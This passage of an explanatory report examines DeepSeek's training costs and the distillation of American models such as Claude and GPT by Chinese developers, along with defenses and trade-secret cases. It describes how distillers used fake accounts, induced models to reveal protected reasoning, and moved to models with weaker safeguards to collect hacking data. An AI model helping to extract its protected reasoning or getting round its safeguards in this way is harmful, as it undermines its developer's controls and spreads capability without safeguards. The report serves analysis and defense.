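| **Both** | **2,935,000** | **$5.870 million** |

The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The hours are believable. The formula for training compute used for GPT-3, with the 37 billion parameters that are active for each token, gives

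6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That works out to about 340 trillion operations a second per chip over 2,664,000 chip-hours, a little over twice what Meta got from its A100s when it trained OPT-175B. The H800 is a newer chip, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster.

So $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate for the final run, but not for the whole cost of developing the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explicitly excludes "prior research and ablation experiments" (tests that remove or change one part of a design to see whether it matters). Final runs took between 10% and 23% of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its compute for V3 cost between $24 million and $56 million.

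The reported figures also leave out failed attempts, except any within the final run, which DeepSeek says it never had to roll back. R1's $294,000 excludes trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model. The 5,000 GPU hours for V3's post-training can't include training the reasoning model that V3 learned from, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have cost more than $60 million to buy at, say, $30,000 each. The training costs also exclude salaries. The R1 paper lists 18 core contributors and more than 100 others. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At that rate, the core team alone would cost $1.8–3.6 million a year, so the compute for R1's extra training cost about as much as one or two months of their pay.

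Operations are more useful than dollars for comparing the two models. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that reinforcement learning added little. If the guess is right, DeepSeek needed a tenth of the compute, but the guess could easily be off by a few times in either direction. Some of the saving also came from improvements in training methods during the seven months between the releases of GPT-4o and V3.

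### The charge that DeepSeek left out the cost of copied data

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained this way. They list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3.

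Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3, in December 2024, and R1, in January 2025:

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
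| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini," "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear |

Eight of the 12 models came out after R1. Those eight include Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, and the agencies' own period covers all three only if "mid-2025" runs to the end of September. OpenAI never sold a model called exactly GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. The first might be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, but the nearest match for the second is GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

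The most likely explanation is that the agencies also used "R1" and "V3" for later versions. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025. An updated R1 followed in May. Either could have learned from Claude 3.7. But the $5.6 million figure, which DeepSeek published in December 2024, is for the first V3. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini could have contributed to that model.

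There is separate evidence of copying in that period. Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The article argues for sanctions but accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much any such campaign helped.

The agencies are right that the figure leaves out the cost of data, whether copied or not, because DeepSeek counted only chip time. But buying the data would have been cheap. The 800,000 examples in R1's largest training set come to about 4.3 billion tokens. Even buying all of those tokens at o1's launch price of $60 per million would have cost about $260,000. The "true cost" is only large if it includes what American companies spent on developing the models that produced the data.

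DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (2026) or to Bloomberg for *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common practice. Bo An, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the public evidence doesn't support the claim that distillation was the core of these companies' work, whether or not they had used American models' outputs (冯, 2026, *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据*).

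DeepSeek comes closest to answering in the revised R1 paper, which predates the advisory. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have gained knowledge from them indirectly, but they say they did not deliberately include such text. Their account covers only the main training run, not the source of V3's later training examples, some of which DeepSeek reused for R1.

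DeepSeek may well have used GPT outputs somewhere in V3, but those outputs are a poor explanation for R1's reasoning. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the AIME in DeepSeek's comparison, too low for it to have supplied many of the solutions that took R1-Zero to 77.9%. The stronger o1 could have supplied them, but OpenAI hid its reasoning traces.

### Knowing that it can be done

Everyone who read OpenAI's announcement learned that reinforcement learning on written reasoning works and keeps working as compute grows. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer shows that something is possible, others put serious effort into it.

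An invented example shows how much this can save. Suppose a company has ten ideas for making a model reason, and each costs $5 million to test. It thinks there is a one-in-five chance that exactly one of them works, and otherwise none does. If one works, the company will find it after 5.5 tests on average, for $27.5 million. If none does, it will spend $50 million and get nothing. Its average spending is

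0.2 × 27.5 + 0.8 × 50 = $45.5 million

for a one-in-five chance of success, or $227.5 million per success. Now a rival announces that it has a working model. The company knows that one of the ideas works, and its expected cost falls to $27.5 million, 88% less, although the rival has said nothing about its method. If the rival also lets slip that it used reinforcement learning, and only two of the ten ideas involve that, the cost falls again, to $7.5 million.

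The saving depends on how surprising the result is. If the company had already put the chance of success at four in five, the announcement would have saved it only 31%. That may be why GPT-3 had such an effect on the doubters at Google and DeepMind. Even if a developer hides its method, selling the model shows others that such a model is possible.

AlphaFold 2 and its academic rival, RoseTTAFold, show how much a follower can achieve with this kind of knowledge. The academics knew that DeepMind's program predicted a protein's shape directly from the sequences of related proteins, and they knew its main types of component. They didn't know its detailed architecture, the error measures used to train it, or its training techniques until DeepMind published them, on the same day that RoseTTAFold's paper appeared. Without those details, they trained their program on 64 chips for four weeks and got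 most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The missing details probably account for some of the remaining gap, but RoseTTAFold's smaller compute budget may also have contributed, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

Epoch AI also reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the o1 method within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, secrecy about the method barely delayed a leading rival. Even so, Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7, arrived five months after o1. After working out a method, a company still has to train a model with it, test it and prepare it for customers.

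### Can ideas make up for a tenfold compute gap?

In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that clever engineering mostly can't replace compute, although R1 had seemed to show that it could. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and a follower in that position has to get ten times as much out of each chip to match the leader. An idea that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the gap at tenfold, so a shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

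A small developer could try to have better ideas. It loses less when a risky experiment fails, and a shortage of chips pushes developers to economize, as DeepSeek did with GRPO. But testing ideas takes compute, some ideas help more at larger scale, and the leaders can hire the best people. Google came up with the Transformer and OpenAI with reasoning models, and both had plenty of compute.

Leaders can also copy followers. DeepSeek published R1's recipe, so OpenAI could read it the next day. Distillation is the shortcut that most favors followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows the gap by a factor of several, but less than ten. It says that its evidence is limited and that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this estimate.

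R1 is a weaker counterexample than it appears. By Epoch AI's estimates, it matched o1 in mathematics with a tenth of the compute, but OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, the month before R1's release. The technique was also new and still needed little compute. R1's extra training took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3, so having ten times as many chips wasn't yet much of an advantage. Guo and colleagues write that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each answer took so long, and R1 improved less there. A richer developer could have run more tests at once.

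The lags themselves offer a rough check on Epoch AI's conclusion. If the leaders' training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a follower that trails by *t* months is behind by a factor of

*g*<sup>*t*/12</sup>

Training compute at the frontier has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate a tenfold gap should put a follower 17 months behind. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, which corresponds to a factor of only 2.6. Followers have therefore made up the remaining factor of 3.9 by using their compute better. Efficiency improvements that everyone shares make each month of lag worth more. If they add another threefold a year, which is an assumption, *g* is 15. The table shows how much of a tenfold gap followers have made up in each case, and also for the four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in 2026:

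| | Seven-month lag | Four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 5 | 3.9 times | 5.8 times |
| *g* = 15 | 2.1 times | 4.1 times |

All four figures fall between two and six, which fits Epoch AI's view that followers can make up for a severalfold disadvantage but not for the whole gap. The test is crude because the tenfold gap comes from total spending at two small companies, and Alibaba, for one, is much richer. If the typical gap is smaller than tenfold, followers have made up less than the table suggests. Benchmark scores may also overstate the abilities of followers' models that are tuned to the tests.

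Under the same formula, the lag would grow by about eight months with *g* at 5, or about five months with *g* at 15, if the leaders' advantage rose from tenfold to thirtyfold and followers' shortcuts helped no more than they do now.

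## Copying through the customer interface: the distillation of Claude and GPT models

When a developer sells access to a model through an API, a rival can train its own model on the answers. In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, and the counts it published add up to more than 200 million requests and their answers.

### What distillation transfers

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google gave distillation its name in 2015. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In the strict sense of the word, distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and the student gives it *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, training makes this sum as small as possible:

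−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *q*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is," and the teacher gives Canberra a 90% probability of coming next and Sydney 6%. The student learns both the right answer and which wrong answer is most likely.

An API customer usually sees only the token that the teacher picked. If that is token *k*, the student can only minimize

−log *q*<sub>*k*</sub>

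which is how developers train a model on any other text. Because the teacher picks each token as often as its probability dictates, the second formula averages out to the first over many answers. A copier working through an API gets a noisier version of the same lesson and makes up for it with volume. People now use "distillation" for both.

DeepSeek's own small models show how much this can transfer. The company took existing open-weight models and trained them on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues also gave one of the starting models a long course of reinforcement learning instead, which allows a direct comparison:

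| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Same starting model, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 55.0% | 47.0% |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 33.8% | 28.9% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The 32-billion-parameter copy kept 80% of R1's advantage over guessing with a twentieth of its parameters, though it could already answer some of the questions before it was trained on R1's outputs. The smallest copy kept only 19%. The third row matters most to a follower, since it shows that training on a stronger model's outputs improved a mid-sized model much more than thousands of rounds of training on its own attempts.

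DeepSeek was distilling its own model, which is normal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the technique as legitimate and widely used, and says frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about which companies may distill which models.

### Anthropic's accusations

Around the time of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning traces. It raised the subject again in a memo to American lawmakers on February 12, 2026, writing that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other frontier labs, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google reported an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries the same month.

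Anthropic then reported much larger numbers on February 23. It named three companies and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so none of the three could have been an ordinary customer.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with over 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek sought to copy Claude's reasoning, and had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

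Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million exchanges. The exchanges covered programming, data analysis, images, and agent work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task.

MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, nearly all about programming and tool use. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company can begin distilling a model on the day it launches, whereas a follower that has to work out a new method for itself may need months to start.

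The numbers grew over the summer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven companies:

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
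| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

Alibaba's exchanges with Claude peaked at nearly 3 million a day, and Anthropic says they helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba also used Claude to work on model designs and build practice environments for reinforcement learning.

The September report also claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. If this is right, some people who chose Moonshot's Kimi were unknowingly talking to Claude, and Anthropic received confidential data from them that it did not want. Requests that DeepSeek relayed exposed live login credentials for a Russian government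 database.

For some of its distillation material, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so a company can now distill a model without sending it a request.

### The US government, OpenAI and the replies

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same complaint in an April memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him as warning that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In the memo, the White House promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that this would deter anyone in China.

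In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement," and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They give dates and lists of models, but don't estimate how much distillation improved any Chinese model.

Some of the lists are odd. The discussion of DeepSeek's training costs covered the problem with its list. Moonshot's includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a license allowing almost any use, so learning from it is hardly an attack. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic doesn't mention this in its account of Moonshot. It describes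 only one attempt to distill Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up.

OpenAI disclosed its own case on September 30. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company first saw low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators induced the models to reveal protected reasoning, and that nobody broke the company's encryption or got into a database.

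Four prompts per user is far fewer than Anthropic's figures show. OpenAI may have caught the intruders early, or counted only the requests it was sure of. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected.

The public evidence for this is thin. Anthropic describes its evidence, including technical details of the requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI gave no basis for blaming Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Outsiders can't check either company's claim. But several organizations that can see different parts of the traffic have named the same companies, and it would be surprising if they were all wrong about the basic fact.

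Chinese officials have responded more forcefully than the companies. The Chinese embassy called the April memo "pure slander," according to PC Gamer, and the commerce ministry later dismissed the advisory as well. Johnson's article includes no reply from Moonshot. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't address the charge of using thousands of fake accounts.

### How much does it help?

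Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took up this question as soon as Anthropic made its February accusations. Token counts give a first idea of the scale. DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each. If the exchanges with Claude were equally long, which is only a guess, the totals would be:

- DeepSeek, February report: 0.8 billion tokens
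- Moonshot, February report: 18 billion
- MiniMax, February report: 70 billion
- Alibaba, September report: about 810 billion

The first is less than a fifth of the data that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, so it probably did not make a large difference by itself. Alibaba's is almost 190 times the size of that fine-tuning dataset. But that is still only about 5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3, so no distiller on this list could have skipped the expensive first stage of training. The real numbers could be several times higher or lower, because programming agents send very long requests and often get short replies, and much of the traffic consisted of grading and cleaning data.

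The amount of copied data isn't a very good guide to how much the copier gains, though. In early 2025, academics from Stanford and elsewhere trained a model called s1 on just 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Gemini. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 27% to about 57%, with some help from a technique that made it think for longer. The starting model must have had most of the necessary mathematics already, and the examples taught it to use what it knew. A company with a strong base model may therefore gain a lot from a small number of very good traces.

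Anthropic tested whether hiding a model's full reasoning traces makes it harder to copy. It trained copies of its own model, Claude Opus 4.8, and gave them SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, a copy trained on full traces scored 80.4% and one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 faults. Anthropic's own best models took about six months to make a similar gain on this test, from 72.5% in May 2025 to 80.9% that November.

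The experiment measures only what full traces add to summaries. Measuring the effect of distillation as a whole would require the score of the same student trained without any Claude data. Still, 71.8% is a good score, which suggests that someone who has only summaries and final answers can train a capable programming model, at least if the student is large enough.

Anthropic says its research shows that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also says the gains extend to other subjects, so a student model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. That matters a good deal for proliferation, because the student doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's September report gives no figures for either claim, and independent researchers should test both.

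Lambert is cautious mainly because a copier who uses distillation still needs large-scale reinforcement learning. That training works on the model's own attempts, so transcripts of another model's attempts are only a starting point. DeepSeek reached a similar conclusion from its small models, finding that distillation was cheap and effective but that going beyond the current frontier would probably take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

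Even here, a teacher model can save a distiller money. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Alibaba used it to build practice environments, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the programming environments behind its customers' sessions. The leading developers spend heavily on these environments. A distiller still needs chips to run the practice, but it can get the grading and much of the practice material for the price of API calls.

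Given this evidence, Epoch AI's tentative guess that distillation cuts compute needs severalfold seems reasonable. If the factor is three, the formula that converts compute gaps into lags implies that ending all distillation would put followers another five to eight months behind, roughly doubling their current lag of four to seven months. They would still have working laboratories, large training runs and plenty of their own ideas, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of what these companies do.

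### What Anthropic did about it

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The defense has three layers.

The first measure restricts access to the reasoning. Customers see a summary, and newer models limit what API customers can change in the part of a conversation that precedes the reasoning. The second uses classifiers, programs that look for attempts to extract reasoning and block them. The third penalizes repeated attempts with tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they started.

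Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is 10 to 100 times lower. This figure covers only reasoning tokens, so distillers could still be collecting ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so some of the drop may come from distillers who are still extracting tokens but have learned to look like ordinary customers.

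A 99% cut may also leave enough exchanges to distill a model. If it applied in full to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1.5 million would remain, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to make its distilled models. A 90% cut would leave 15 million. Such cuts would hurt a company that needs great variety, but they wouldn't stop one that needs only a thousand well-chosen problems.

### What the defenses cost

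These defenses also affect honest customers. Wallstreetcn reports that some developers have to update their software to work with the new restrictions on conversations. The classifiers block some legitimate requests, though Anthropic puts the share below 0.1%.

Anthropic's upper limit for the classifiers' false-positive rate is 0.1%. That is low, but distillation is rare too. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of a million requests come from distillers and the classifiers catch 900 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would also block 999 of the 999,000 honest requests. More than half of the blocked requests would then be innocent, and Anthropic would charge for them. If the true rate were 0.01%, only a tenth would be innocent.

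Anthropic also says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away distillers who wanted to buy trillions of tokens, though it hasn't given a dollar figure. At Claude Opus 4.6's list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, one trillion tokens would bring in between $5 million and $25 million, and ten trillion between $50 million and $250 million. Anthropic could afford to lose that much, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion.

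Academic researchers have proposed ways to show customers the traces while making them less useful for copying the model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes slightly changing the probabilities from which the teacher picks its tokens. The answers stay about as good, but a student trained on the traces learns much less from them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues) proposes that the model's owner rewrite the traces before the customer sees them, either to make them less useful for training or to leave a watermark that shows up in any student. A watermark wouldn't prevent copying, but it could settle some disputes about who copied a model, and it wouldn't harm anyone else.

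The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the data becomes less valuable. If developers do this in secret, a customer suspected by mistake has no way of finding out, and so can't complain as they could if their request were blocked.

Anthropic has already tried hidden limits for a related purpose. In June 2026 it said it would make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, on certain work that could help develop competing models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind, and he was unhappy with the justification. At that point, Anthropic's measures against distillation itself were visible to the user.

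### One guarded model among several

A distiller doesn't need any particular teacher. It needs one that is clearly better than its own model, and several companies sell one.

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.ai tried to collect training data on hacking from Anthropic's best model, Fable. Fable's safeguards made the results so poor that Z.ai's staff gave up and switched to the leading model of another American developer. They also used Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

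The incentives make this worse, because distillers pay. Suppose two companies sell equally good models, and distillers will spend $200 million a year with whichever of them lets them in, or split it if both do. Suppose also that the resulting copy costs each company $150 million a year in lost sales, whichever model it learned from. The profit or loss for each, in millions of dollars, is then:

| | B guards its model | B does not |
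|---|---|---|
| **A guards its model** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −150, B: +50 |
| **A does not** | A: +50, B: −150 | A: −50, B: −50 |

Each company earns more by leaving its model unguarded, whatever the other does. So both leave their models unguarded and lose $50 million, though they would have lost nothing if both had guarded them. These numbers are invented, but Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic complains of essentially the same problem in its own industry, where defense is expensive, the distillers are customers, and doing nothing is easier. Anthropic wants other developers and the platforms that resell their models to add defenses too.

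Anthropic shares technical warning signs with other developers and cloud providers, and OpenAI shared what it had learned with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This sharing helps companies recognize the same intruder, but doesn't oblige them to block it.

Even if all American companies cooperated to block distillation, anyone may still train a model on the outputs of an open-weight model such as R1, including its reasoning traces. Open-weight models are usually some months behind the frontier, so the companies could only keep distillers from learning from newer models.

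### Who gains from stopping it

The companies making these accusations would profit from the remedies. Cheap Chinese models take customers from them, so they gain financially from anything that makes those models worse or delays their release. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have pressed the US government to act, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), and Trump officials have threatened sanctions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could also solve the problem.

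Anthropic has used the February findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. In its view, people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese companies as proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress came from American models. Distilling at scale also takes advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. The argument is coherent, but it depends on distillation having contributed a lot, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. The timing of the October post also suited Anthropic, which published its share prospectus that month.

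The accusations may still be true even though the companies have a commercial motive for making them. Anthropic has given up revenue to keep distillers out, which suggests it believes they do harm. The commercial motive is a better reason to doubt the companies' claims about how much distillation helps, for which they publish little evidence, than to doubt that it happened.

A different objection is that the rules apply to far more people than the seven companies. Developers' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models with the outputs, and the ban applies to Alibaba, a start-up with five employees and a doctoral student alike. In its February memo, OpenAI complained about university research labs as well as Chinese companies. Its definition of adversarial distillation covers any systematic, unauthorized use of a model's outputs to help train another. Anthropic defines illicit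 distillation more narrowly, as covert and on an industrial scale, but its terms of use don't limit the ban to such cases.

Researchers have already lost access to Gemini's reasoning traces, which prominent early research on reasoning models depended on. Google used to show the traces but later hid them, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation. The s1 project, which used a thousand examples and published everything it did, would be much harder to repeat with a closed model today.

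American law makes a more sensible distinction, at least for now. Lawyers at LawAI, a research institute, think that distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to count as theft of trade secrets. They argue that the concept would have no limits if every breach of a company's terms were theft. By their reasoning, a student who collects a thousand answers under her own name has at most broken a contract. They take false identities and forged credentials much more seriously, since those could support a case under computer-fraud law, so a company with 5,000 fake accounts may have committed fraud.

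Developers could write the same distinction into their terms, for instance by allowing registered academics to train on a limited number of outputs. This would do them little harm, because a few thousand examples in a published dataset are no substitute for 151 million private ones. The best argument against it is the s1 result, in which training on a thousand good traces improved a model substantially. Anyone, including Alibaba, can download a published dataset of that size.

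## Trade secrets, departing staff and stolen files

Distilling a model captures only the outputs it produces for customers, but an employee may be able to take the weights, the training code, or knowledge of which experiments failed. Each of these lets a rival avoid part of the cost of replicating the model.

### What a leak is worth

The value of a leak depends on how much compute the recipient has. Take the invented model from the break-even example, which cost $3 billion to develop, including $300 million for the final training run:

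| What leaves | What a rival can save | What it still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All $3 billion | One or two servers to run a copy |
| Code and documents | Part of the $2.7 billion spent outside the final run | The $300 million run, and engineers who can make the code work |
| What people know | Part of the same $2.7 billion, mostly by avoiding failed experiments | The final run, the remaining experiments, and the new hire's pay |

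Someone without a large cluster of chips can use stolen model weights but not the training code. The code may also be of little use to a company that already has good code of its own. Cottier guessed that OpenAI's training code would have saved Meta only two weeks in replicating GPT-3. Leaked code probably most helps a company that has enough chips for a large training run but lacks methods as good as the leader's.

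What people know is useless without compute too, but unlike stolen weights, it carries over to the next model.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, he began uploading Google's files to a personal account. By April 2023 he had taken more than 2,000 pages, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models. They also included chip designs, some of which were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

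Ding founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan, in 2023. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. That December, less than two weeks before resigning from Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he stole the files for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. But on August 20 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts stand. MLex, a legal news service, quotes an earlier ruling in which Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit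 himself and Zhisuan. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble."

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller (2026) reports as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. Each theft count carries a maximum of ten years in prison. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

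The sentence is short compared with some others. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, mentions a chemist who was sentenced to 14 years in prison in 2022 for stealing formulas for can coatings. But her convictions included economic espionage, the charge that failed against Ding.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three entities connected with it. Americans may no longer invest in any of them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. VOA Chinese's report on the sanctions repeats the espionage verdict, which the judge had overturned two months earlier.

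It's hard to find any effect on proliferation in this case. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The lawyer had an obvious reason to say so, but the public reports don't describe any machine that Zhisuan built from the files. Even with a perfect set of plans, the company would have needed someone to manufacture Google's chips or sell it thousands of other chips. A large Chinese technology company with a chip program could have done much more with the same 2,000 pages.

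### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Xuechen Li joined xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok and had access to every part of the company's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, says he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on July 25, 2025. That was the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

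xAI says that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten document with his lawyer present, and admitted trying to hide it. The company accused him of taking its "entire code base," according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The day before xAI sued, the FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room, and it has told him that he is the subject of a criminal investigation.

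xAI says the files could save OpenAI and other competitors billions of dollars in research and "years of engineering effort." That seems too high for OpenAI, which had been building language models for longer than xAI had existed and already had a working code base. The claim is more believable for a company well behind both of them, provided it has the chips.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts, for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. He also had to list everywhere he had stored it. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. Because the order was temporary and Li's lawyer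 had conceded that the judge would issue one, it is not a finding that Li stole anything.

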